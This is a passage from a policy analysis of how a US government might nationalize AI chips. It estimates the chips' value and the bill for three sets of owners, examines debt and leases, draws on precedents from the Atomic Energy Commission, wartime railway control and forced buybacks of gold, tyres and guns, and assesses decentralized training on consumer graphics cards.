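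Blackwell chips have kept nearly all of their value. The B200 rents for 88 percent as much as the B300, which puts its value at about $37,700, roughly what it cost new. Temple 8's *The Architecture of the Future*, an investment newsletter, argues that a B200 bought for $40,000 in late 2025 would cost more to replace a year later because memory has become more expensive. But the newsletter predates the reports of unsold servers, and used machines sell at some discount, so 90 percent of the original value seems a reasonable guess.

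| Chips | Owners paid | Share of value left | Resale value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell and newer | $450 billion | 90% | $405 billion |
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | $150 billion | 50% | $75 billion |
| Older chips and slower models for China | $45 billion | 20% | $9 billion |
| Google, Amazon and AMD | $80 billion | 70% | $56 billion |
| Total | $725 billion | 75% | About $545 billion |

The last two percentages are guesses, but they have little effect on the total. Each ten-point change in the Blackwell percentage moves it by $45 billion. If Blackwell chips sold for 60 percent of their original price and the rest sold for correspondingly little, the world's stock would fetch about $370 billion. If memory stayed scarce and Blackwells sold for 10 percent more than they had cost, the stock would fetch about $690 billion.

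These prices assume that owners sell a few chips at a time to ordinary buyers. Nobody could sell 13 million chips at once for that much, but the legal test is based on a normal sale, so a government couldn't claim a discount for buying in bulk.

### What the chips could still earn

An investor would value a chip by the rent it will bring in, minus the cost of running it. The six-year contract price of about $4.00 an hour is a better guide to that rent than the spot market, because a buyer can't count on earning $10 an hour for years.

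The running cost can be estimated from Nvidia's backstop price. Nishball and colleagues calculate that a cloud company renting at that price would earn zero or slightly less on its investment. At an average of $2.36 an hour for six years, each chip brings in about $124,000, so its total cost must be about the same. A B300 with its share of the server costs about $59,000 (the $43,000 chip plus 38 percent). The remaining $65,000, or about $1.20 an hour, pays for electricity, space and staff.

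A Blackwell chip clears $2.80 an hour, or $24,500 a year if somebody is always renting it. Most of these chips are less than a year old and have about five years left. Discounted at 10 percent a year, that income has a present value of $93,000 per chip. Nvidia had sold 3 million Blackwells by October 2025 and has sold roughly 6.2 million since then if they cost $43,000 each. On this measure, the total of about 9.2 million chips is worth about $855 billion.

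The 4 million Hopper chips add about $115 billion, assuming they rent for $2.74 an hour now, their rent falls 18 percent a year, and they cost $1 an hour to run and last three more years. There are no reliable rental prices for the other makers' chips, but if they are worth 1.6 times their cost, as the Blackwells are, they add $125 billion. The world total is about $1.1 trillion.

The total depends most on the hourly rent. Each extra dollar an hour adds about $305 billion for the Blackwells alone. At $2.36 an hour, the whole stock would be worth about $460 billion. At $6, still well below November's spot prices, it would be worth $1.8 trillion. The chips' lifespan has the next largest effect. Shortening the Blackwells' lifespan by two years would cut their value by nearly $300 billion.

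A chip that costs $59,000 with its server could bring in $93,000 after costs, which suggests that chips are not the only scarce thing. A cloud company also needs a building with enough electricity, a loan and a customer with good credit, and Nishball and colleagues think that by mid-2026 finance had become one of the biggest obstacles. Part of the rent pays for having all of these at once. A government that took only the chips could reasonably refuse to pay for the rest, though owners would probably argue for the rental figure in court. They might have some success, since there is no resale market to check that figure against.

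### The bill for three sets of owners

A US law would reach only part of the world's stock. American companies own about 85 percent of world capacity, counting the hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI and a share of the smaller owners. If a fifth of that is in data centres abroad, around 70 percent of the world's stock is on US territory. That fifth is an assumption, and each ten-point change in it would move the US bill by about 12 percent.

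The five hyperscalers own 71 percent of capacity but account for only about 60 percent of what owners spent, because Google and Amazon got their own chips cheaply. The five hold about 58 percent of Nvidia's output and most of what the other makers have sold.

| Scope | What owners paid | Resale value | Remaining rental income |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock | $725 billion | $545 billion | $1.1 trillion |
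| Range for the world | $700 billion to $900 billion | $370 billion to $690 billion | $460 billion to $1.8 trillion |
| Chips on US territory | $510 billion | $380 billion | $760 billion |
| Five hyperscalers, including chips abroad | $440 billion | $330 billion | $660 billion |

For chips on US territory, a settlement between $400 billion and $750 billion seems most likely. The hyperscalers' custom chips could raise their share. A Trainium2 is about two-thirds as fast as an H100 and costs Amazon a sixth as much, so Amazon would be much better off with a payment based on computing capacity than with one based on its costs.

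These figures exclude buildings and power supply, which the government could avoid buying if it left the chips where they were and paid for space. Otherwise, at CoreWeave's 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, Nvidia's 13 million Hopper and Blackwell chips would need about 20 gigawatts. Assuming a building cost of $10 million per megawatt, the data centres would add $200 billion worldwide, and probably more, because Blackwell chips use more electricity than the ones CoreWeave had at the time.

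The cost is also rising quickly. Nvidia forecasts $130 billion in revenue for the quarter to January (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). Most of that should come from data centres, so a three-month delay would add more than $100 billion to the world total.

### Loans, leases and joint ventures

Much of the money a government paid for the chips would go to lenders, because the companies that run the chips bought them with borrowed money. In a typical chip-backed loan, a cloud company sets up a subsidiary that owns the chips and holds the customer's contract. Lenders advance money as the equipment arrives, and the customer's payments go first to repay them. If the payments stop, the lenders can take the chips.

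According to Nishball and colleagues, lenders usually provide 70 to 80 percent of a project's cost. They want its cash flow to cover interest and repayments at least 1.3 times, and they look mainly at the customer's credit. CoreWeave pays 5.9 percent on part of an $8.5 billion loan backed by a contract with Meta, but around 10 percent on unsecured bonds.

The largest arrangement of this kind is SpaceX's lease of up to $51.3 billion of GPUs. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX's own credit supports the lease and that SpaceX puts in 15 percent in cash first. CoreWeave has been the most regular borrower. It closed a $2.6 billion loan in August, and *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) notes that the lenders will depend on new customers for the chips in the loan's last two years. In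 December CoreWeave set terms on another loan, of $4.3 billion over six years, for its Meta contract (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips*, 2026).

When the government takes mortgaged property, the lender's claim generally passes to the payment. Suppose the cloud company with 1,000 chips worth $30 million still owes $24 million on them.

| Payment | Lender gets | Cloud company gets |
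|---|---|---|
| $36 million, the lawful export price | $24 million | $12 million |
| $30 million, the domestic market value | $24 million | $6 million |
| $20 million, under a price ceiling | $20 million | Nothing |

A price one-third below market value would wipe out the cloud company and cost the lender $4 million. Whether the lender can recover that money depends on the loan. CoreWeave guaranteed the August loan itself, so its lenders could pursue the parent company. The $8.5 billion loan mostly gives lenders no such claim, so they would bear the loss. Lenders would probably lobby hard against price ceilings.

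Other creditors are further back in line for payment. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, read seven of the company's loan agreements and found that each deal's cash pays off its own loan first. If compensation followed the same order, payment for one set of chips would reach the parent's bondholders only after that set's lenders had been paid in full. CoreWeave also says that customers have paid in advance on 70 percent of this year's deals, and that it expects about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits within three months. Because the company is using that money to build, a customer who had paid for chips that the government then took might have a good claim to a refund but wait a long time to receive it.

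Leased chips belong to the leasing company, which would receive the payment and pass most of it to its lenders. The company using the chips could claim only the value of its lease, which is worth something if the rent is below the market rate. Its contract may leave it worse off. Aircraft leases, for example, often treat a government seizure as the loss of the plane and require the airline to pay an agreed sum.

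Joint ventures can also separate ownership of a data centre from ownership of its chips. Meta and funds run by Blue Owl, an investment firm, set up a $27 billion venture for the Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. The funds own 80 percent and Meta owns 20 percent. The $27 billion covers buildings, power, cooling and connections, but not chips. If the government took only Meta's chips, the venture would receive no compensation, although its building would be worth much less without a tenant that had a use for it.

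Nvidia also has more than $170 billion at stake in its support for smaller clouds, according to The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*. Under its backstops, Nvidia promises to rent capacity that the clouds can't sell. If the government took the chips, there would be no capacity to rent, so Nvidia might owe nothing and the lenders would have only the government's payment to rely on.

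Debt would make the government's payment harder to divide but no larger, since the government would pay for the chips once, however many people had a claim on them. Debt would also make a low payment more dangerous. Nishball and colleagues expect AI debt to grow from hundreds of billions of dollars in 2024 and 2025 to more than $7 trillion by 2029. If they are even half right, underpaying for the chips would soon be a problem for banks and pension funds as well as technology companies.

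### Next to the federal budget and the Manhattan Project

The US government spends about $7 trillion a year, including around $900 billion on defence. Buying the chips on its territory for $510 billion would take about 7 percent of annual federal spending, or more than half of the defence budget. At $760 billion, the purchase would cost more than four-fifths of the defence budget.

That is a lot of money, but Congress authorized a similar sum, $700 billion, to rescue the banks in October 2008. A government that bought the chips could also rent them out, and at 2026 rents it could recover the price within a few years. But rents could fall, or the state could run the chips less well than their owners did. If the chips lost 18 percent of their value in the first year, the government would lose about $90 billion on a $510 billion purchase, before counting any rental income.

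The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. The chips would cost $510 billion, about fifteen times as much. The gap is much smaller relative to the economy, because $2 billion was nearly 1 percent of US output in 1945, while $510 billion is about 1.6 percent now. Cost is therefore a weaker reason than it first appears for thinking that chips are harder to nationalize.

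The timing of the payment matters more. Congress had already paid for the plutonium and enriched uranium, out of several wartime budgets, when it decided in August 1946 who should own them. The Atomic Energy Act could therefore transfer the material at no further cost to taxpayers. For chips, Congress would have to find the money and vote on the transfer at about the same time, and most of the money would go to some of the richest companies in the world and their lenders.

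## Taking over data centres without stopping their work

If the government bought the chips in the United States for the $510 billion their owners spent on them, it would still need servers, networks, buildings with enough electricity, and people who know how to run it all. The chips would also be in use when they changed hands, and some users would notice an interruption within seconds.

### What a chip needs around it

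H100s are normally installed eight to a server. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the cloud company with 1,000 chips would need 1.5 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cooling and electrical losses add another 10 to 70 percent, so this fairly small company uses enough electricity for well over a thousand American homes. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips often come in racks of 72, and each rack draws about 130 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary machine room can power or cool.

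Moving the chips to government buildings would waste much of their value. In May 2025 CoreWeave said it took about three months to install new hardware and start earning money from it, though by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks, according to Epoch AI. Those times were for new machines going into buildings that were ready for them. At the market rent of $2.50 an hour per chip, leaving 1,000 chips idle for three months would cost $5.5 million in lost rent.

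The owner's software and staff are harder to replace than the building. The software assigns jobs to chips, keeps customers' data separate and bills them, and each large cloud company has written its own. Google is the extreme case, because TPUs make up about three-quarters of its capacity and it designs the chips and much of the software that runs on them. A government that took the TPUs without Google's engineers would own machines that few other people know how to run at that scale.

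A law that nationalized only the chips would still have to secure the buildings, software and staff by lease or contract. The Atomic Energy Commission avoided this problem because it received the plants and contracts together with the plutonium.

### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 cover the chips that the five largest developers of advanced AI own or rent. The shares below are fractions of an assumed 16 million H100e in operation worldwide.

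| User | H100e in use | Share of working capacity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 4% |
| Everyone else | About 9.9 million | 62% |

The figures for DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are the least certain because their parent companies don't publish how they divide their chips. DeepMind could have been using between 1 million and 2.5 million. The five developers' share has probably risen since, as OpenAI alone planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 spending.

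Some of the other 62 percent is inside Google and Meta. If Epoch AI's rough guess about DeepMind's share is right, Google used about 740,000 H100e for services such as search, advertising, translation and maps. Meta probably used a little over 800,000 to choose posts and advertisements, which support an advertising business of more than $200 billion a year. Together these are about a tenth of the world's working capacity.

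That leaves about half of the total. Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown, but the likely users include smaller AI companies, people running freely available models, and researchers and businesses working on images, sound, biology and robotics. A government would need a much better breakdown to know whose service a takeover could interrupt.

The people who depend on a chip are often not the customers who rent it. OpenAI serves about a billion people on rented computing. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that may equal another quarter of OpenAI's capacity. Chip owners also rent from other companies. Meta has signed contracts to rent from Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius, and Epoch AI reports that Google rents from SpaceX. A hospital that buys a transcription service may not know whose data centre runs it.

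The government also uses AI that runs on privately owned chips. Some federal agencies were evidently using Anthropic's technology when President Trump told agencies to stop in February 2026, and Anthropic ran mostly on chips belonging to Amazon and Google. A badly handled takeover of those chips could have interrupted the government's own work.

Some uses of AI chips can be put off. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training, so a week's interruption would delay that work by a week and perhaps lose some of it. The other half went to answering users, who would get no answers until the chips were running again.

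### Keeping the operators as contractors

The easiest way to avoid an interruption is to leave the same people in charge of the machines. The Atomic Energy Commission did this when it took over the Army's nuclear plants in 1947. Tennessee Eastman ran the magnetic separation plant at Oak Ridge, Carbide and Carbon Chemicals ran the gaseous diffusion plant, and General Electric ran the Hanford reactors. The Commission kept these contractors, made the Army's district engineer its acting deputy general manager, and told his staff to carry on. It reported that the transfer took place "without any interruption in continuity of operations".

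In the 1946 Act, the U.S. Congress allowed companies to produce fissionable material in the Commission's plants if they reported on their work, accepted frequent inspections and got permission before subcontracting any of it. James Ramey, in *Economy in Government Contracting*, describes how this worked by the early 1960s, when he was one of the commissioners. The Commission decided what work to do, and the contractor decided how to do it. The Commission paid the contractor's costs plus a fixed fee, and it had to approve most subcontracts above $10,000 and salaries above $25,000. About 135,000 people worked in the programme, only 7,000 of them as Commission employees.

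Ramey admits that a fixed fee gave contractors no profit motive to cut costs, but he argues that it also gave them no reason to cut corners on safety, and that comparing contractors' costs made them compete anyway. The workforce at the gaseous diffusion plant fell from about 5,000 in 1958 to 2,600 a few years later. Ramey was defending his own agency, and he credits much of the saving to better technology, but the record suggests that a government can own a complicated plant without running it badly. It can also change operators, as the Commission did at Hanford in the early 1960s. According to the GAO, Congress's audit agency, General Electric chose to leave and the Commission divided the work among several firms.

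Similar contracts would probably keep data centres running, but they would cost far more. At the running costs estimated earlier, about $1.20 an hour for a Blackwell chip and $1 for an older one, electricity, space and staff for the Nvidia chips on US territory would cost about $90 billion a year. The Commission's operating costs in the early 1960s were $2.7 billion a year, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. Customers' rent could cover the $90 billion only if the government kept the customers.

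The bigger problem is that the operators of data centres want the chips for themselves. Carbide had no use of its own for uranium-235, but Google would run the government's TPUs while needing them for search and DeepMind and renting some to Anthropic, a competitor. Officials could weigh Carbide's output, but they would find it much harder to check whether Google had given its own jobs the best machines. A contractor paid for keeping costs low, instead of a fixed fee, might also skimp on maintenance of a plant it doesn't own, as Ramey points out.

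No outside customer lost a service when title to fissionable material passed to the Commission, because the material's main customer was the government. The closest thing to a public service was the supply of radioisotopes, which was already running when the Commission took it over. The handover is good evidence that contractors can keep a plant running, but it doesn't show what would happen if thousands of paying customers shared the plant with the state.

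### The railways under federal control

The railways are a better test. President Wilson took control of them on 28 December 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War, and returned them on 1 March 1920. War traffic had jammed the eastern terminals, and antitrust law had kept the companies from fully pooling their trains. Wilson made his Treasury Secretary, William McAdoo, Director General of Railroads as well. McAdoo's *Report to the President* (1918) counts 2,905 companies with about 1.7 million employees.

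The government rented the railways and never took title, as Burns, in *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)*, points out. The U.S. Congress (1918) set the terms in the Federal Control Act, which became law twelve weeks after the takeover:

- Each company could receive up to its average annual operating income for the three years to June 1917. The government kept anything above that and covered any shortfall, with a fund of $500 million to start.
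- The government had to return each railway in substantially as good repair as it had found it.
- Customers could still sue a railway, which couldn't defend itself by saying that it was now an arm of the government. Courts couldn't seize its property, however.
- The President could change rates without waiting for the usual regulator, which could review them afterwards if someone complained.
- Control had to end within 21 months of the proclamation of peace.

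The Act also left the railways' money with the officers who already handled it and let them keep paying ordinary expenses without a new vote in Congress. A chip law would need a similar provision, because a data centre has to pay for electricity while officials complete the paperwork. The trains kept running even though McAdoo's staff were still negotiating the standard contract with the railway companies in September 1918.

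The companies' presidents stayed on at first as the government's agents. McAdoo later made the senior operating managers give up their company posts, arguing that "no man can serve two masters". The same rule would make sense for data centres but would be harder to apply. A railway could separate the people who ran trains from those who looked after shareholders, whereas the engineers who run Google's chips may also work on the products that use them.

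The results were good for the war effort. When McAdoo took over, about 180,000 more loaded freight cars than normal were waiting on the eastern lines, and by the following summer the backlog was gone. This is McAdoo's account of his own work, but Cunningham (1929), in *Transportation*, agrees that the government relieved the congestion within months and ran the railways effectively. They carried more in 1918 than in any earlier year, although Burns puts the increase in freight over 1917 at only about 1.8 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing which traffic went first and running fewer, fuller trains.

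McAdoo raised freight rates by an average of 25 percent, cut passenger trains, required permits for shipping nonessential goods and asked the public to stop travelling unnecessarily. Many ordinary customers accepted these burdens because the country was at war, but a government that took over data centres in peacetime couldn't count on the same patience.

The government also lost a lot of money. An official estimate published in Time magazine in the 1920s found that expenses had exceeded receipts by $1,123.5 million over the 26 months. Guaranteeing the companies' earnings for six months after the return cost another $536 million, bringing the total to about $1.7 billion, not far below the $2 billion cost of the Manhattan Project. The companies also claimed $768 million for poor maintenance, and Burns writes that they got back worn rails and a backlog of repairs. The National Archives' *Guide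 to Federal Records* shows that the agency spent its later years settling accounts and didn't close until 1939.

The payment rule would fit AI companies badly. The railways were an old business with fairly steady traffic, while the world's computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025. If a cloud company's income tripled every year, its three-year average would be less than half of the latest year's income. The 1918 Act let the President agree on a different sum when recent spending on equipment had not yet shown up in earnings. That exception would normally apply to AI companies, so officials would have to negotiate almost every payment.

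### Honouring or cancelling the contracts

A government that honoured every customer's contract would avoid most of the disruption, but it would get little computing power for itself. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, and Meta's $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave runs to the end of 2031. A chip installed in 2025 would be six years old by then, about as long as owners expect one to last. The state would collect rent and could refuse to renew, which may be enough if it mainly wants revenue. But honouring the contracts would be a poor way to get chips for an emergency or to stop a private company from training a dangerous model next year.

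Cancelling contracts would give the state computing power at once, with OpenAI and Anthropic alone accounting for almost a fifth of working capacity. But users would lose ChatGPT and Claude, as would companies that have built products on them. Other clouds couldn't replace that much capacity quickly. Many customers would also have no right to compensation for their broken contracts.

The owners' own products are a separate problem. Google has no contract to rent chips from itself, so officials would have to write one before the takeover, or Google's advertising system would have no legal right to the machines it runs on. Google's internal work and Meta's chips together came to about 3.4 million H100e, including what their AI laboratories used. Neither precedent involved a former owner who needed the property back the same day to run another business.

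The government could also let companies keep serving users but stop them from training new models. This would suit a government worried about dangerous AI and wouldn't disrupt most of the public. But the same chips can usually do both jobs, so OpenAI could move some back to training unless the operator watched what each chip was doing.

### Rationing computing time

If the state and other users shared the capacity, somebody would have to decide who came first. Before the takeover, the railways put priority tags on important freight. Railway Age's *The Great Railroad War*, a review of a book on the subject, reports that in some regions up to 85 percent of freight had priority, which made the tags nearly useless. Cloud customers would seek priority in the same way, and hospitals, banks, defence suppliers, power companies and the AI companies that serve them would all have decent claims to it.

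McAdoo could do better because he controlled every line and could refuse to accept goods for shipment. His staff could also see whether a shipment was coal or furniture. A cloud operator knows how many chips a customer is using and for how long, but it usually doesn't inspect the work, and customers with trade secrets or medical records would object if it did. Officials would have to rely partly on what customers told them.

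Limiting how much computing each customer can use would be simpler than judging what they use it for. At the end of 2025, a cap of 100,000 H100e would have affected all five of the largest developers but not a hospital's transcription service, unless that service depended on one of the five. It would also have left OpenAI with less than an eighth of the computing it was using just to answer its users.

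## Buying chips from millions of small owners

A law that took the chips in large data centres would still leave perhaps 150 million gaming and workstation cards with their owners. On paper, these cards have almost half as much computing capacity as all the AI chips in data centres. Most of them are too small and too poorly connected to train an advanced model together, so a government that mainly wanted to control advanced AI would gain little by collecting them. Buying them would make more sense if it feared misuse of models that anyone can download, because a single card can run many such models.

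### How much computing power is in home computers

Manufacturers have shipped a little over 100 million graphics cards since January 2024. This total adds up quarterly figures from Jon Peddie Research, a firm that tracks the graphics market, with estimates for two missing quarters. TechPowerUp gives the firm's figures for early 2024, when shipments were about 9 million a quarter, and I-Connect007 gives 11.5 million for the last quarter of 2025. *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* gives 12.5 million for the second quarter of 2026.

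Many older cards are still in use. TweakTown's *Latest Steam data shows GeForce RTX 50 Series growth* reports that the RTX 3060, a model from 2021, was the most common card in the April 2026 hardware survey of users of Steam, Valve's games store. Adding 50 million for cards sold before 2024 seems reasonable, but the total could easily be off by a third. The firm's forecasts of the installed base have changed a lot. GFreeman's *JPR*, a news post from late 2024, reports a forecast of 119 million cards by 2028, and the firm's latest is 193 million by 2030.

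The next step is to convert the cards to H100e. Nvidia's specifications give these peak 8-bit speeds:

| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations a second | H100e | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | 102 | 0.05 | 12 GB |
| RTX 4060 | 242 | 0.12 | 8 GB |
| RTX 5070 | 494 | 0.25 | 12 GB |
| RTX 4090 | 1,321 | 0.67 | 24 GB |
| H100 | 1,979 | 1 | 80 GB |

Most buyers choose the cheaper models, so 0.15 H100e is a fair average for cards sold since 2024. A hundred million of those cards come to 15 million H100e. Fifty million older cards at 0.05 each add 2.5 million, for a total of about 17.5 million. The data-centre stock was around 40 million H100e in October 2026.

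The survey allows a rough check on one model. TweakTown puts the RTX 5070 at 3.62 percent of Steam users in July 2026. Steam had 132 million monthly users in 2021, so that share would mean about 4.8 million cards, or 1.2 million H100e. If that is right, owners of this one gaming model together had more computing capacity than CoreWeave had at the end of 2025. The survey isn't very precise, though, because it covers only users who choose to take part, as Khan points out in *NVIDIA RTX 5060 Saw The Biggest Jump In Share*.

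A law would also have to specify which GPUs it covered. Most computers have a small GPU built into the main processor. Peddie's *Q3’25 PC GPU shipments increased by 2.5% from last quarter* reports that 76.6 million PC GPUs of all kinds shipped in three months and forecasts that almost 3 billion will be in use by 2029. If the law covered "GPUs" without setting a minimum speed, it would take nearly every personal computer.

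The cards themselves would be cheap. *Global add-in board market* (Peddie, 2025) values the 12 million cards shipped in the third quarter of 2025 at $8.8 billion, or about $730 each. If a quarter of the world's cards are in the United States and a used card is worth half its original price, the government could buy all the US cards for about $14 billion, less than 3 percent of what owners paid for the data-centre chips on US territory. It would get 4.4 million H100e, equal to about a sixth of the country's data-centre capacity.

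### Why the total overstates their use for AI

Training a large model takes a lot of memory and fast connections between chips, as well as computing speed. A model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training) take up roughly one gigabyte per billion if each is stored in 8 bits. Just storing a 72-billion-parameter model this way would fill the memory of six RTX 5070s, and training needs several times more memory than that.

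Chips inside a data-centre server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, which is tens of thousands of times slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that home computers would take 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, if they used the simplest method, in which every machine sends its full results to the others after each step.

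Gamers also switch their computers off, play games on them and move house. A network built from their cards has to keep working as computers join and leave, and somebody has to persuade or pay the owners to take part.

Running a finished model is much easier than training one, since a single card can do it if the model fits in memory. Much of the work in reinforcement learning, which teaches models to reason by trial and error, also consists of running a model many times and scoring the results. Epoch AI describes the INTELLECT-2 project, in which more than 800 machines did this over the internet. Gaming cards are therefore a greater concern for what people do with freely available models than for the development of the next leading model.

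### Training over ordinary internet connections

Engineers have found ways to train models over slow connections, and the results have improved quickly. In the most common method, each participant keeps a full copy of the model, trains it on different data for a while, and then sends the others a heavily compressed summary of what changed. This greatly reduces communication, but every participant needs enough memory for the whole model. According to *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), that usually means a server with several data-centre GPUs.

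*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes training a model with 1.2 billion parameters in what it calls the first run that anybody could join without approval. Less than a year later, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues used a similar payment system to train a model 60 times as large (*Covenant-72B*, 2026).

| Model | Year | Parameters | Calculations in training | Who could take part |
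|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Approved owners of H100 servers |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | About 5 × 10²³ | Anyone with eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10²² | Anyone with a suitable 24 GB card |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in data centres and released in 2023. Lidin and colleagues show convincingly that slow connections need not waste much computing time, since the machines training Covenant-72B spent only about 70 seconds communicating for every 20 minutes of calculation. But each participant used eight B200s, which together cost at least $260,000, so the participants were small data centres rather than gamers.

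Pluralis-8B is the better test of what small owners could do. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (*Agora*, 2026) divided the model's 32 layers into seven stages, so no participant had to hold the whole model. A coordinating program sent each batch of text through one machine per stage and back. The signals between stages were about a hundredth of the usual size. Machines working on the same stage averaged 5 percent of their parameters in the background every 20 steps, and the system skipped any machine that dropped out.

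The run lasted 40 days in May and June 2026 and used 330 outside machines. Although they joined 669 times and left 607 times, the network reached 63 percent of the efficiency of an H100 cluster. This is an advance, since earlier projects had mostly needed data-centre servers.

It was also small. At most about 60 outside machines could take part at once, alongside 44 that the company Pluralis Research ran itself, and the company's machines handled the first and last stages. All the machines together had about as much computing power as 40 H100s. Based on the paper's efficiency figures, the same training would have taken roughly 21,000 hours of H100 time, costing about $58,000 at October's rental price.

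Most of the outside machines probably weren't home computers either. Their median system memory was 504 GB, compared with 16 or 32 GB in a typical gaming computer, and their median download speed was 703 megabits a second. About 45 percent had workstation or data-centre cards. Many of the machines look like rented servers with consumer cards inside. The entry rules required a card with 24 GB of memory, more than the RTX 5070 and most other gaming cards have.

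The world probably has enough cards for such a network to do a training run the size of GPT-4's. Training Pluralis-8B took about 100 machines for 40 days. Scaling that up in proportion, a run the size of GPT-4's would need about 26,000 similar machines for 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that the full-copy method would need about six times as many calculations with 10,000 participants, and a penalty that size would raise the number to roughly 160,000 machines. If 3 percent of the world's cards have 24 GB or more, there are about 4.5 million of them.

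Organizing the owners would be hard. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, peaked at a speed that could have completed a GPT-4-sized run in about 100 days. But its volunteers were giving spare capacity to medical research during the pandemic, which is easier to ask for. Epoch AI finds that training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest training runs overall. It still doubts that internet projects will reach the frontier this decade, because they would need far more participants.

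That forecast assumes AI companies can keep building data centres. If the government owned the large ones, developers who lost access to them would have a much stronger reason to pay gamers for computing time. Their models would probably still stay years behind the government's. But regulators would have more trouble finding thousands of home computers than large data centres, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes as easy to detect.

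### Four purchases from the public

Governments have on several occasions forced ordinary people to sell their property, and the results suggest what share of graphics cards a forced sale might bring in.

During the US banking crisis of 1933, people withdrew gold from banks, which drained the reserves that backed the dollar. *Roosevelt's Gold Program*, by Richardson, Komai and Gou, explains that a March 1933 law let the Treasury Secretary compel people to surrender their gold coins. President Roosevelt's order of 5 April gave them until 1 May to take gold to a Federal Reserve Bank or any of its member banks, which paid the official price in paper money. The Treasury could pay the cost of transporting it. Each person could keep $100 in coins, and the order exempted rare coins and gold that jewellers, dentists and others needed for their work. Violators faced up to ten years in prison.

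According to Coin World's *Government calls in American gold*, about $450 million of gold coin was officially in circulation shortly before the order, though few people used it. In January 1934 the Treasury still listed about $287 million as outstanding. By those figures, a little over a third of the coin came back. The true rate was probably higher, because people had lost, melted or exported many of the missing coins long before.

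The first prosecution failed because the President had signed the order instead of the Treasury Secretary. The government still took the defendant's gold, more than 5,000 ounces held at a large New York bank. Later cases were mostly against dealers and people with more than a few coins.

Most of the country's gold was in the Federal Reserve Banks, and Congress took that separately in 1934. The text in the Federal Reserve Board's *Federal Reserve Bulletin* (1934) transfers "all right, title, and interest" in it to the United States in exchange for credits at the Treasury. The 1946 Act used almost the same words for plutonium. The government could take title to gold held by a few institutions by statute, but it needed thousands of bank counters and a threat of prison to collect coins from the public.

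Japan's conquests in South-East Asia cut off most of America's natural rubber. In October 1942 the US government told motorists that they could keep five tyres per car and had to sell the rest to the government. The Railway Express Agency, a parcel company, collected the extra tyres from people's homes. A federal corporation then paid for each tyre by cheque or in war savings bonds, up to the legal maximum price for its size and condition.

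The rule worked because of petrol rationing. To get ration coupons, drivers had to certify that they had no more than five tyres per car and list the tyres' serial numbers. Officials didn't need to search garages because most people with spare tyres also wanted to drive.

In 1996, after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania, Australia's federal and state governments agreed within two weeks to ban semi-automatic rifles and most self-loading and pump-action shotguns. Owners had about a year, ending in 1997, to take the guns to police stations or mobile collection points. The government paid owners the market value as of March 1996, before the attack. It used published price lists, and valuers priced the guns that weren't listed. Farmers who could show a need for certain low-powered guns could keep them. The government funded the buyback with a one-year increase in a health levy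 on income.

In March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and Parliament banned most semi-automatic guns the following month. Police collected the guns at several hundred events in halls and sports grounds between July and December, and some dealers also accepted them. Owners received between 25 and 95 percent of a list price, depending on the gun's condition. Collectors and professional pest controllers could apply for exemptions, and small-calibre rifles with small magazines stayed legal. Owners could also have some guns altered to comply, at the government's expense.

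| Purchase | Amount handed in | Estimated compliance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, 1933 | At least $160 million of coin | Over a third, probably more | Paid in paper money; the government later profited |
| Tyres, 1942 | Roughly 10 million | Unknown | Probably tens of millions of dollars |
| Guns, Australia | About 640,000 | Disputed; about a fifth of all guns | Just over A$300 million, plus administration |
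| Guns, New Zealand | About 60,000 | Between a quarter and nearly all | About NZ$100 million, plus up to NZ$35 million in administration |

The ranges for guns are wide because records were missing. Several Australian states hadn't registered rifles and shotguns, so nobody knew how many banned ones there were. New Zealand licensed gun owners but didn't register most of their guns, and estimates of how many it had banned ran from 55,000 to 240,000. A government can therefore spend a lot on a purchase like this and never find out whether most owners complied.

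### What carries over to graphics cards

Graphics cards have serial numbers, as tyres did, but no office keeps a record of who owns which card. New Zealand's police could write to about 250,000 firearms licence holders, but officials buying graphics cards would have to start from shops' sales records and warranty registrations, which miss most second-hand sales.

Software might do the job that petrol coupons did in 1942. Gamers regularly update Nvidia's driver, the program that lets a computer use its graphics card, and a government could order Nvidia to require proof of registration for updates. That would probably reach most gamers, but it would work much less well against people who use their cards for AI, because old drivers keep running and a competent user can avoid updates.

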